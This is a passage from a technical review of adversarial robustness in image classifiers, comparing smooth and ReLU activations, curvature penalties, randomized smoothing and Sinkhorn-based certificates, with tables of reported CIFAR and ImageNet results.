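The caps never lowered test accuracy here. On two networks they made the training images harder to fit. Accuracy on attacked training images fell from 100% to 76% for AlexNet with ReLU and from 87% to 73% for the two-layer network, while test accuracy rose by 4 and 17 points respectively. On the other five networks, training accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Farnia and colleagues' bound on the difference between training and test error contains the factor 1/(γ − L), with the product-of-norms bound in place of L, which suggests that caps should bring test accuracy closer to training accuracy. With caps, clean accuracy after ordinary training stayed at 79% for AlexNet and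 rose from 80% to 83% for ResNet.

These caps were probably too loose to guarantee a single peak. For AlexNet trained on projected gradient attacks, the best cap was 1.6 per layer. With three ELU layers of that norm, the bound on L is already about 34, while γ in the CIFAR-10 experiments with WRM was at most about 0.2. So the table shows that moderate caps are good regularisers, but not how much performance would suffer under caps tight enough for the theorem.

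In the table's comparison of ReLU and ELU, the ReLU figures may also be too high because the attack uses gradient ascent, which can get stuck on a ReLU network.

The caps add little to the running time of WRM, about 2% on AlexNet, because most of that time is spent on the attack. On Inception, the recorded time fell by 38%, which the extra computation cannot explain, so small differences between these timings are unreliable.

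### Training for low curvature directly

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, make the activation's curvature something the network learns. They use a centred softplus,

ln((1 + exp(βz))/2)/β

which approaches ReLU as β grows and the straight line z/2 as β shrinks to zero. Ordinary softplus is unsuitable for small β, because its value at zero, (ln 2)/β, becomes enormous and grows further with each layer. The training loss includes a penalty on every β. The method also fixes the spectral norm of each convolution at 1 and penalises how much batch normalisation can stretch its input.

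They measure normalised curvature, the spectral norm of the loss's Hessian divided by the length of its gradient. Multiplying the loss by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. The inverse of the ratio is roughly how far the input can move before the gradient changes by as much as its own length, so the inverse is a local counterpart of G/L. The table gives results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Standard training used a softplus with β = 1,000 as a stand-in for ReLU.

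| Training | Normalised curvature | Gradient length | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack of length 0.1 | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 271 | 19.7 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 100 s |
| Low curvature | 70 | 22.0 | 77.3% | 39.7% | 160 s |
| Gradient penalty | 89 | 8.9 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 270 s |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 25 | 9.9 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 350 s |
| Adversarial training | 64 | 8.0 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 500 s |

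Lowering the curvature to a quarter of its value reduced clean accuracy by about a tenth of a point but raised accuracy under attack by only two points. The gain was small because the gradient had a length of about 20, so a perturbation of 0.1 can raise the loss by about 2 even if the loss is perfectly linear. Low curvature keeps the gradient about the same nearby, which helps only if the gradient is already small. Adding a penalty on the gradient brought accuracy under attack close to that of adversarial training and took 70% as long.

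The networks ranked in the same order under a stronger attack from a standard test suite. Accuracy was 22.1% for the standard network, 23.7% for the low-curvature one, 52.5% for the one with both penalties, and 55.2% for the adversarially trained one. Combining both penalties with adversarial training gave 59.2%, with clean accuracy 1.3 points lower than under standard training. The adversarial training was light, with three attack steps of total length 0.1, so a heavier version might have widened its lead.

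Srinivas and colleagues also tried the components separately. The centred softplus and its penalty alone reduced normalised curvature to 57, lower than the full method did, with 77.3% clean accuracy. Fixing the norms of the convolutions alone raised it to 359, presumably because batch normalisation undid the restriction. Fixing the norms accounts for most of the extra running time, so on this network a version without that step would have been faster and worked as well. On other architectures, though, an unpenalised layer might compensate for the penalised ones.

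The inverse of normalised curvature, which measures the distance over which the gradient is informative, rises tenfold, from about 0.004 for the standard network to 0.04 for the one with both penalties. The larger value is still less than the attack length of 0.1. The figures are averages measured at test images, so they do not prove that γ exceeds L anywhere else. Srinivas and colleagues derive a bound for all inputs that includes the width of each layer as a factor, but their penalty omits the widths and adds the layers' contributions instead of multiplying them. Reducing a proved bound lowers accuracy much more. The curvature penalty that Entesari and colleagues used to obtain certificates reduced a CIFAR-10 convolutional network's clean accuracy by 19 points.

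## Do smooth activations give more robust networks in practice?

Most adversarial training sets a hard limit on the change to each pixel instead of penalizing distance, so even a smooth network doesn't guarantee a single peak. Experimental results on whether smooth activations still help vary widely. On ImageNet, replacing ReLU with a smooth activation has raised robust accuracy by nine percentage points. On CIFAR-10, standard smooth activations often do worse than ReLU, while sharper versions often do slightly better.

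### Nine points on ImageNet

Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet for 100 passes through the data, using one-step attacks that could change each pixel by up to 4/255. They used the same settings for every activation, then tested each network with 200 steps of projected gradient ascent under the same limit. ReLU gave 68.8% clean accuracy and 33.0% robust accuracy, while SiLU gave 69.7% and 42.3%. Every other smooth activation they tried also beat ReLU on robust accuracy. ELU reached 41.1%, and the sharpened softplus with α = 10 improved least, reaching 38.7%.

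Most of these activations also give nonzero outputs for negative inputs, unlike ReLU. To rule this out as the cause, Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which is 0 for negative z and z − ln(1 + αz)/α for positive z, with α adjusted during training. It reached 40.3%, so smoothing the positive side alone gave most of the gain. They started α at 400, where SmoothReLU differs from ReLU by only 0.015 at z = 1, so very little smoothing was enough unless training lowered α a lot.

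They repeated the comparison on stronger networks:

| Network | ReLU | SiLU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.0% | 42.3% | 9.3 |
| Four times wider | 36.7% | 45.1% | 8.4 |
| Larger images (380 pixels across) | 36.9% | 44.1% | 7.2 |
| Three times deeper | 39.4% | 46.0% | 6.6 |
| Wider, deeper and larger images | 46.3% | 51.2% | 4.9 |

The gain roughly halves from the first row to the last, but it is still large. ResNet-50 with SiLU was more robust than a ReLU network three times as deep.

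The best network in "Smooth Adversarial Training", an EfficientNet-L1 with SiLU, reached 82.2% clean and 58.6% robust accuracy, compared with 72.7% and 47.0% for the previous record holder. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of smoothness, because the earlier network already used softplus, which is also smooth, and had a different architecture.

### Better attacks or better weight updates?

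Xie and colleagues tested how smoother gradients affect the attack and the weight update separately. They kept ReLU in the network but, when computing gradients, replaced its slope with σ(10z), the slope of the sharpened softplus.

| Where the softplus slope replaced ReLU's | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| in the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| in the weight update | 69.4% | 35.8% |
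| in both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Using the smoother gradients in the weight update helped more than using them in the attack. It also lowered the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59, so the network fit its training data better. Using them in the attack made the perturbations more damaging. A one-step attack on an undefended ResNet-50 left 12.9% accuracy with the softplus slope and 16.9% with ReLU's own slope. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the difference was only 0.7 points.

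More computation did not give a ReLU network the same benefit. Training with two attack steps instead of one raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points. Doubling the training length lowered the training loss to 2.62 and raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points, but robust accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Xie and colleagues attribute this to ReLU's poor gradients. Overfitting is another possible explanation, since the network fitted its training data better but became less robust on new images.

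Smoother gradients account for 3.9 points of SiLU's 9.3-point gain. Putting the sharpened softplus into the network added 1.8 points, and replacing it with SiLU added the remaining 3.6. The sharpened softplus is already smooth, so something other than smoothness must explain that last gain.

### Does a jump in ELU's slope do the same damage?

ELU with scale a is smooth only at a = 1, while CELU is smooth at every scale. Xie and colleagues used this to test smoothness in another way. The table gives robust accuracy at each scale, starting from a = 1, where the two functions are identical:

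| Scale a | Robust accuracy, ELU | Robust accuracy, CELU |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| 1.2 | 40.8% | 41.2% |
| 1.4 | 39.1% | 40.8% |
| 1.6 | 37.4% | 40.8% |
| 1.8 | 34.9% | 40.9% |
| 2.0 | 33.2% | 40.6% |

At a = 2, ELU's slope jumps by 1 at zero, as ReLU's does, and its robust accuracy is almost the same as ReLU's 33.0%.

This test changes both the jump and the steepness of the slope, though. At a = 2, ELU's slope just below zero is 2, so each layer can double small differences between inputs, while CELU's slope never exceeds 1. The loss of robustness could come from the steeper slope as well as from the jump. Scales below 1 would have separated the two, because they produce a jump without any slope above 1, but Xie and colleagues tested only scales from 1 to 2.

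### Stronger attacks on ImageNet networks

Xie and colleagues obtained all their ImageNet figures using projected gradient ascent. They ran the attacks of up to 200 steps described earlier on their SiLU network, and also tried larger perturbations on it. At 16/255 per pixel, the network's accuracy fell to zero, as it should if the attack works.

AutoAttack, a harder test, combines several attacks that need no tuning, including a random search that doesn't use gradients. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) reports that a ResNet-50 with ReLU had a robust accuracy on ImageNet of 32.26% under projected gradient ascent and 26.41% under AutoAttack. With GELU, the network matched DeiT-S, a small transformer that scored 35.50% under AutoAttack. The gain therefore remains under the stronger attack, at about nine points, though this result is for GELU and not SiLU.

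The gain depends on how the network is trained. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) describes a shorter schedule, which starts from a network trained on clean images and then trains it on one-step attacks. With this schedule, replacing ReLU with GELU in ResNet-50 raised robust accuracy only from 28.1% to 29.6%, measured with two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks. Against perturbations with a Euclidean limit, which the training had not included, the same change lowered accuracy from 16.7% to 13.6%.

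### Mixed results on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks of 8/255 and tested it with AutoAttack. Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU beat it by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU did significantly worse than ReLU. They also had higher error than ReLU on the training images, by 4.1 points for SiLU and 10.6 for ELU, so their problem was not overfitting.

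Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, found that SiLU was the best activation, beating ReLU by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 alone and by 1.13 points with 500,000 additional images. The ranking of the other activations changed when they added the images, and they concluded that ReLU "remains a good choice". Their repeated runs of ordinary adversarial training varied by about a quarter of a point, so SiLU's lead is small but probably real.

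*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared activations while also varying other training settings. On ResNet-18, robust accuracy against a ten-step projected gradient ascent attack was 54.30% for softplus, 53.58% for ReLU, 52.21% for GELU and 52.08% for ELU. On larger networks, softplus gained at most about half a percentage point over ReLU under AutoAttack and did slightly worse in some comparisons.

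Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, mattered far more. On a 34-layer ReLU network, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%. For ELU, CELU and tanh, Pang and colleagues had to use 0.00005, because 0.0005 made those networks much worse. Comparing activations at the same weight decay can therefore accidentally favour one of them.

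*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) avoids this by tuning weight decay separately for ReLU, SiLU, softplus and GELU. Under basic adversarial training, ReLU was at least as good as the smooth activations in most combinations of dataset and network size. But SiLU clearly beat ReLU under a longer schedule of 400 passes that averaged the weights over time and used the TRADES method. TRADES adds the loss on clean images to a penalty on how much an attack can change the predictions.

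*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) compares eleven activations, including softplus, GELU and SiLU, in ResNet-18. ReLU gave the best combination of clean and robust accuracy.

### Robust overfitting

Late in adversarial training, robust accuracy often keeps rising on the training images while it falls on test images, which is called robust overfitting. The usual remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point where robust accuracy on held-out images was highest.

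Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with ten-step attacks of size 8/255. On CIFAR-100, the ReLU network's robust accuracy peaked at 25.9% and ended at 18.8%. With SiLU, it peaked at 25.8% and ended at 24.3%. SiLU prevented most of the decline but did not raise the peak. On CIFAR-10, SiLU's peak was lower than ReLU's, at 49.4% compared with 51.1%.

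Singla and colleagues attribute the smaller decline to low curvature and show that smoothness is unnecessary. Leaky ReLU has a kink at zero, but its slope changes by only 1 − a there, where a is its slope for negative inputs. With a = 0.5, robust accuracy was 52.7% on training images and 48.7% on test images, a gap of 4 points, compared with 33 points for ReLU.

The total change in slope between z = −0.5 and z = 0.5 puts smooth and kinked activations on one scale, which peak curvature can't do because it is unbounded at a kink. This change measures how far an activation is from a straight line over inputs of moderate size. The table lists it beside Singla and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at the end of training. The sharpened SiLU is z·σ(αz), and LiSHT is z·tanh(z), a smooth function shaped like the absolute value.

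| Activation | Change in slope | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, α = 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| SiLU | 0.48 | 56.2% | 48.9% |
| Leaky ReLU, a = 0.5 | 0.50 | 52.7% | 48.7% |
| Leaky ReLU, a = 0.3 | 0.70 | 63.1% | 49.6% |
| GELU | 0.73 | 65.5% | 49.3% |
| Leaky ReLU, a = 0.2 | 0.80 | 69.6% | 49.3% |
| SiLU, α = 2 | 0.86 | 69.7% | 49.6% |
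| ReLU | 1.00 | 82.5% | 49.3% |
| SiLU, α = 10 | 1.05 | 89.2% | 50.6% |
| Leaky ReLU, a = −0.2 | 1.20 | 85.9% | 48.2% |
| LiSHT | 1.71 | 92.3% | 47.2% |

The more an activation's slope changes, the better the network fits attacked training images, and this pattern is nearly the same for smooth and kinked activations. The range of ±0.5 is arbitrary, but the pattern suggests that low-curvature activations reduce overfitting mainly by making the network closer to linear, and so less able to memorise.

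A small gap between training and test accuracy is not a benefit in itself. The sharpened SiLU with α = 10 had a gap of 38.6 points, wider than ReLU's, but also the highest robust accuracy on test images. With early stopping, it still beat ReLU by 0.33 points in robust accuracy and 1.24 points in accuracy on clean images.

Singla and colleagues also varied network width. A SiLU network of width 4 was as robust at the end of training as a ReLU network of width 15, but very wide ReLU networks did as well as the best SiLU ones. They conclude that low-curvature activations may not help wide networks.

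### More data favours sharper activations

If near-linear activations help by preventing memorisation, they should help less when there is too much data to memorise. In *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) trained a 28-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 plus six million images from a generative model. They trained against ten-step attacks with perturbations of about 8/255 and tested with AutoAttack.

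| Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 78.86% | 49.14% |
| ELU | 81.09% | 50.79% |
| SiLU | 84.90% | 55.10% |
| ReLU | 85.92% | 59.27% |
| SiLU with learned α | 86.47% | 60.37% |
| Softplus with learned α | 86.60% | 60.94% |
| PSSiLU | 87.02% | 61.96% |

The first four rows are ordered by how much the slope changes between −0.5 and 0.5, from 0.24 for softplus to 1 for ReLU. The last three are smooth activations with trainable shapes. PSSiLU is z(σ(αz) − β)/(1 − β), where α sets the sharpness and β tilts the function for negative inputs. Dai and colleagues used one α and one β for the whole network, so PSSiLU added only two parameters. The network with PSSiLU scored 61.96%, which was then the top result in its category on RobustBench, a public leaderboard.

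PSSiLU scored 1.6 points higher than the plain learned SiLU on this network and 3.0 points higher on ResNet-18. This is puzzling, because Dai and colleagues penalised β and training drove it to zero, where the two functions are identical. They suggest that the extra parameter helped training reach a better solution. Chance may also have contributed, because they trained each network from a single random seed.

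Without the synthetic images, the result differs between the two versions of the paper. On the wide network, SiLU scored 47.51% and ReLU 45.98% in the 2021 preprint, but in the version that Dai and colleagues published in 2022, SiLU scored 48.39% and ReLU 51.95%. ReLU's score rose by about six points, more than any advantage over ReLU in either version's table for this network. The learning-rate schedule may explain the change, since the preprint describes a gradual decrease and the published version describes two sudden drops. The published text still reports that PSSiLU gains 2.28 points over ReLU without extra data, which matches the preprint's figures, but the new table puts PSSiLU 0.48 points below ReLU.

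The published version also tests how an activation's outputs for negative inputs affect robustness. Robust accuracy was highest when these outputs were close to zero, as with ReLU, and fell by up to four points as they moved away from zero in either direction. Pang and colleagues had likewise found that CIFAR-10 networks did worse with activations that can output negative values, such as ELU and tanh.

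### Is there a best sharpness?

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the sharpness of three activation functions: the sharpened softplus, the sharpened SiLU, and z times the slope of the sharpened SiLU. The largest curvatures of these functions are α/4, α/2 and α, respectively. For each function and each whole value of α from 1 to 50, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured its robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255.

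The three functions gave quite different results at the same α, but their curves nearly coincided up to a curvature of 15 when plotted against the largest curvature. Robust accuracy was highest at curvatures between 4 and 10. The same range was best on a wider network, with two other training methods, and on CIFAR-100.

| Activation | Largest curvature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
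| ELU | 1 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| ReLU | no bound | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Third function | 7 | 86.08% | 54.49% |
| Sharpened softplus | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| Sharpened SiLU | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

Yu and colleagues trained only one network for each setting, so the exact limits of the range are uncertain. But the three networks at a curvature of 7 scored within 0.3 points of each other, so their lead of about three points over ReLU is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead may still be slightly too high, since Yu and colleagues tuned the sharpness of their own functions but not the others.

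Peak curvature doesn't fully explain the differences in robust accuracy. ELU has a higher peak than GELU, but its robust accuracy is 8.6 points lower. ELU's slope changes by only 0.39 between −0.5 and 0.5, compared with 0.73 for GELU. The slope of the sharpened SiLU with a curvature of 7 (α = 14) changes by about 1 over the same range, as ReLU's does, so it is as far from linear as ReLU but has no corner. In this comparison, smoothness itself does seem to help once the activation is sharp enough.

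Dai and colleagues' published version gives some independent support. When α was learned during training on CIFAR-10, it reached 9.38 on the smaller network and 10.90 on the larger one for SiLU, and 27.34 and 39.77 for softplus. These values correspond to peak curvatures of 4.7, 5.5, 6.8 and 9.9, all between 4 and 10. But training adjusts α to lower the loss on training images, which does not necessarily raise robust accuracy on new ones. When Dai and colleagues fixed α in advance, the best value was about 5, which gives the sharpened SiLU a curvature of 2.5. Without extra data, the learned functions were also only 0 to 1.2 points better than ReLU.

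Yu and colleagues explain their range by the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, not the input. Earlier work had linked low curvature in the weights to better accuracy on new data. In networks trained on clean images, Yu and colleagues found that this curvature was lowest when the activation's peak curvature was between 4 and 10. Their formula shows how a larger second derivative in the activation can add to the curvature of the loss, which fits the rise above 10 but doesn't explain the rise below 4. For the rise below 4, they point to a fall in clean accuracy, which suggests that the network is too close to linear to learn well.

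*RCR-AF* (2025), which introduced this family of functions, instead attributes ReLU's weakness to discontinuous decision boundaries. This is mistaken, because a ReLU network's output is continuous and only its gradient is discontinuous.

Yu and colleagues experimented only on CIFAR images, and the ImageNet results do not fit their range. Of the fixed-shape smooth activations that Xie and colleagues tried, the sharpened softplus had the highest peak curvature, at 2.5, and the lowest robust accuracy. SiLU, with a peak curvature of 0.5, had the highest robust accuracy.

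### Why the experiments disagree

The comparison between SiLU and ReLU shows how much the outcome depends on the setting:

| Experiment | Training images | SiLU minus ReLU, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ImageNet | +9.3 |
| Dai and colleagues, preprint | Imagenette, ten classes from ImageNet | +3.6 |
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and 500,000 more | +1.1 |
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | +0.8 |
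| Singla and colleagues, early stopping | CIFAR-10 | −1.7 |
| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | −3.3 |
| Dai and colleagues, published version | CIFAR-10 | −3.6 |
| Dai and colleagues, published version | CIFAR-10 and six million more | −4.2 |

The number of attack steps used in training explains some of this. Xie and colleagues trained with one step, where a better gradient matters most. With ten steps, the attack can recompute its gradient after crossing a kink, so smoothing helps less. But this can't explain the whole difference, because smoother gradients in the attack accounted for only 1.5 points on ImageNet. It also doesn't explain why SiLU did worse than ReLU in Xie and colleagues' one-step training on CIFAR-10.

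Extra data has no consistent effect either. It slightly increased SiLU's lead in Gowal and colleagues' experiments and its deficit in Dai and colleagues'. It does help activations with an adjustable shape more than others. Adding the synthetic images raised robust accuracy on the wide network by 4.7 points for softplus, 7.3 for ReLU and 10.5 for the adjustable PSSiLU.

Tuning may explain more, because weight decay interacts with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation usually comes just before the activation and multiplies the activation's input by a learned scale s. This scale doesn't affect the shape of ReLU, since max(0, sz) = s·max(0, z), but it does change the shape of SiLU, since sz·σ(sz) is s times the sharpened SiLU with α = s. Applying weight decay to s pulls it towards zero, which brings SiLU closer to a straight line. With ReLU, the next layer's weights can fully compensate for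 a smaller s.

This would explain why *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* found that exempting batch normalisation's learned parameters from weight decay is crucial for smooth activations. It may also explain part of the difference between datasets, since Xie and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0001 on ImageNet, while Singla and colleagues used 0.0005 on CIFAR-10. This remains a hypothesis, because nobody in these experiments measured the learned scales.

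Practice is mixed, and so is the evidence. The residual block that *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* recommends uses ReLU, even though SiLU did better with the longest training. Transformers generally use GELU for reasons unrelated to robustness. The comparison with DeiT-S changed the activation only in the convolutional network, so it doesn't show whether GELU makes transformers more robust.

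### Sharper activations weaken the guarantee

Yu and colleagues recommend a range far above the curvature of standard softplus (0.25) or SiLU (0.5), but a guaranteed inner maximisation needs a small L. For three layers of spectral norm 2 and an activation with slope at most 1 and largest curvature c, the composition rule bounds L by 64 + 48c.

| Softplus | Largest curvature c | Bound on L | Longest perturbation covered |
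|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.25 | 76 | 0.105 |
| α = 16 | 4 | 256 | 0.031 |
| α = 28 | 7 | 400 | 0.020 |
| α = 40 | 10 | 544 | 0.015 |

Moving from plain softplus to the middle of the recommended range therefore reduces the size of the perturbations that the guarantee covers by a factor of about five. It also raises the bound on the curvature of the scores by a factor of 28, which can shrink the certified radius for a single input by up to the square root of 28, or about five.

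Keeping the activation's curvature low can also reduce robustness. In Dai and colleagues' experiment with synthetic images, plain softplus had the lowest bound on curvature of any activation tested, and its accuracy under attack was ten points below ReLU's.

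## Can a ReLU network gain the same advantages another way?

Gradient ascent needs a smooth loss to guarantee that it finds the worst case. A ReLU network can have one without changing its activation, because averaging the loss over random input noise smooths out every kink. Other methods replace the search for the worst case with a weighted average, train the network to curve less near each image, or bound each ReLU above and below with curves.

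### Why averaging over noise makes a loss smooth

Let z be Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in every input coordinate. The averaged loss is

ℓ̂(x) = average over z of ℓ(x + z)

This is a weighted average of the loss at every point, with weights that follow a bell curve centred on x. Moving x moves the bell curve but doesn't change the loss at any point. To differentiate ℓ̂, we therefore only have to differentiate the bell curve, which has derivatives of every order. Doing this twice along a direction u of length 1 gives

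second derivative of ℓ̂ along u = (1/s²) · average of ℓ(x + z)·(q² − 1)

where q = u·z/s is the noise along u, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and M. The average is then largest if the loss is M wherever q is beyond ±1 and 0 elsewhere, which gives 0.48·M/s². The lowest possible value is the negative of this, so the smoothness constant of ℓ̂ is at most 0.48·M/s². The bound holds for ReLU, for max pooling and even for a loss that jumps, and it doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

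Singla and Feizi prove a slightly looser bound of 1/s² for a classifier that outputs 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues state a bound of 2M/s² for a general bounded loss. Their proof mistakenly uses s² as the average squared length of the noise, which is actually s² times the number of coordinates, but the argument above shows that their bound is still correct.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so this bound applies only if we cap the loss. If the loss instead has a slope of at most K, a similar argument bounds the curvature of ℓ̂ by 0.80·K/s. For a single ReLU, whose slope changes by only 1, the bound is 0.40/s.

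Adding noise fixes the one-variable example in which gradient ascent on ReLU never left −0.1. With s = 0.25, the averaged ReLU's curvature is at most 1.6, which is below the γ of 2, so there is only one peak. The slope of the averaged ReLU is 0.34 at the start, and ascent climbs to the peak at 0.364. The original ReLU's peak is at 0.4. The peaks differ because ascent now finds the worst case for the averaged loss, and any guarantee applies to that loss, not the original.

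### What the noise costs

Randomised smoothing applies the same idea to predictions. The network labels many noisy copies of an image, and the classifier returns the most common label. Suppose that label has probability at least p₁ under the noise and every other label has probability at most p₂. Yang and colleagues quote the standard certified radius from Cohen and colleagues (2019):

(s/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

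Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In the worst case for p₁, the inputs that receive the top label all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Moving the image a distance r towards that boundary brings it r/s standard deviations closer. With s = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. The formula does not use the network's weights or activation function.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so the certificate relies on samples. In their comparison with smoothing, Singla and Feizi drew 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a failure probability of 0.001. Even if every copy receives the same label, the lower bound on p₁ is only about 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8s. With 100 copies, the limit is 1.5s. The failure probability applies to each image separately, so among 10,000 images, up to about ten certificates could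 be wrong on average.

Noise also blurs fine detail. Suppose a class occupies an interval of width 0.2 on a line, surrounded by a single other class. With s = 0.25, noisy copies of a point at the interval's centre stay inside it only 31% of the time, so the smoothed classifier never predicts the narrow class. Similarly, in one series of CIFAR-10 experiments by Yang and colleagues, clean accuracy fell from 84.6% at s = 0.12 to 81.2% at 0.25 and 71.9% at 0.5.

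Singla and Feizi compared smoothing with their own curvature-based training on MNIST, at a radius of 0.5:

| Network | Smoothing, s = 0.25 | Smoothing, s = 0.5 | Smoothing, s = 1 | Curvature certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, sigmoid | 93.75% | 93.09% | 88.91% | 95.61% |
| 3 layers, sigmoid | 94.00% | 93.03% | 86.58% | 94.99% |
| 4 layers, sigmoid | 93.68% | 92.45% | 84.99% | 93.41% |

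The curvature certificate loses its lead at four layers because its bound loosens with depth, while the smoothing formula doesn't depend on depth. All of these networks used smooth activations, so the table doesn't show how ReLU performs with smoothing.

Randomised smoothing remains an active field. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists extensions to rotations, data poisoning and reinforcement learning. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims to avoid using a single noise level for all inputs, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to speed up certification.

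### Joining noise to the Wasserstein certificate

Yang and colleagues combine the averaged loss with the bound on average loss under shifted data. Their training method, noisy adversarial learning, resembles WRM. At each attack step, it averages the gradient over several noise draws. After the attack, it updates the weights on noisy copies of the attacked image. They usually took four attack steps with four draws each, so each attack needs 16 gradients, about as many as WRM's 15 steps.

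They prove that adding noise never raises the worst-case loss. This follows from how they measure distance, not from a benefit of smoothing. They require the noisy data to lie within the Wasserstein ball around the clean data, so the noise uses up part of the attacker's budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and noise with s = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.5, far larger than the attacks they tested. Applying the duality theorem directly to ℓ̂ avoids the problem because only the attacker's change then counts towards the budget.

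The resulting certificate is a proof if γ exceeds the smoothness constant of ℓ̂ and the noise averages are exact. Yang and colleagues' main experiments did not meet the condition on γ. They used a γ of 1.5, which is 3 on the scale used here, with s = 0.1. The bound on the curvature is then 48M. If we cap the loss at M = 2.3, the cross-entropy of a random guess among ten classes, γ would have to exceed about 111. Keeping γ at 3 would instead require s to be at least 0.61, which is more than half the range of a pixel scaled from 0 to 1.

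### ReLU against ELU with noise

Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each activation, using the same noise and penalty. The table gives accuracy under projected gradient attacks with a Euclidean limit:

| Attack radius | ELU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 85.96% | 85.22% |
| 0.25 | 80.46% | 81.55% |
| 0.5 | 73.48% | 76.84% |
| 1 | 54.65% | 64.66% |
| 1.5 | 33.15% | 48.29% |

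ELU did slightly better on clean images, but ReLU did better under every attack, by 15 points at the largest radius. The ReLU network also had a lower training loss throughout.

The size of this lead is doubtful, because the method's results vary a lot between runs. In another of their tables, a ResNet-18 with the same noise level and the same number of attack steps and noise draws reaches only 39.22% at radius 1, below the ELU network's 54.65%. That table doesn't state its γ, and it uses the weights with the highest clean accuracy, so the two runs may differ in other ways. In another series at s = 0.12, increasing the attack steps in training from four to eight raised accuracy at radius 1.5 from 55% to 77% with one noise draw, but lowered it from 53% to 46% with four draws.

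Such swings suggest that the attacks sometimes miss perturbations that would fool the network. Yang and colleagues used gradient attacks and attacks transferred from other networks, but not AutoAttack. Increasing the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 barely changed the results, but this rules out only the simplest explanation, that the attacks used too few steps. The certificates also give less reason for confidence. On CIFAR-10, their method had much higher accuracy under attack than training with noise alone, but its certified accuracy was about the same or slightly lower.

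The comparison still weakens the claim that robust training needs smooth activations. Noise can provide the smoothness the theorem requires, so a network can use whichever activation fits the data best. ELU also did worse than ReLU in the CIFAR-10 experiments without noise. But Yang and colleagues didn't test the sharper smooth activations that have beaten ReLU on CIFAR-10, so their result is stronger evidence against ELU than against smooth activations in general.

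### A soft maximum instead of a search

Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, change the transport cost instead of the loss. They add an entropy term that penalises moving data to a few exact points, so the worst-case distribution spreads out. The Wasserstein distance with this term is called the Sinkhorn distance. If the weight on entropy is s², the robust surrogate loss becomes

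γs² · ln( average over z of exp( ℓ(x + z)/(γs²) ) )

where z is again Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The exponential gives the highest losses most of the weight, so the formula acts as a soft maximum. As s shrinks to zero, it approaches the hard maximum of the penalised attack. As γ grows with s fixed, it approaches the plain average ℓ̂.

Wang and colleagues prove a duality theorem for this surrogate that doesn't require a smooth loss. In the ReLU example with γ = 2, the true value of the penalised attack is 0.15, but gradient ascent returns 0. Without any search, the soft maximum gives 0.167 for s = 0.25 and 0.150 for s = 0.1.

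The difficulty returns when we estimate the average from samples. At s = 0.1, the draws that matter most are near the peak at 0.4, which is five standard deviations from the start, and only about one draw in 3.5 million goes that far. A thousand draws typically give an estimate of about 0.09, which is too low to certify anything. At s = 0.25, the peak is only two standard deviations away and one draw in 44 reaches it, but the soft maximum is further from the hard one.

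The guarantee does not cover an attacker who moves each image to one chosen point, however small the change. Such an attack produces a distribution that puts probability on single points, and the Sinkhorn ball excludes all such distributions when its reference is Gaussian noise.

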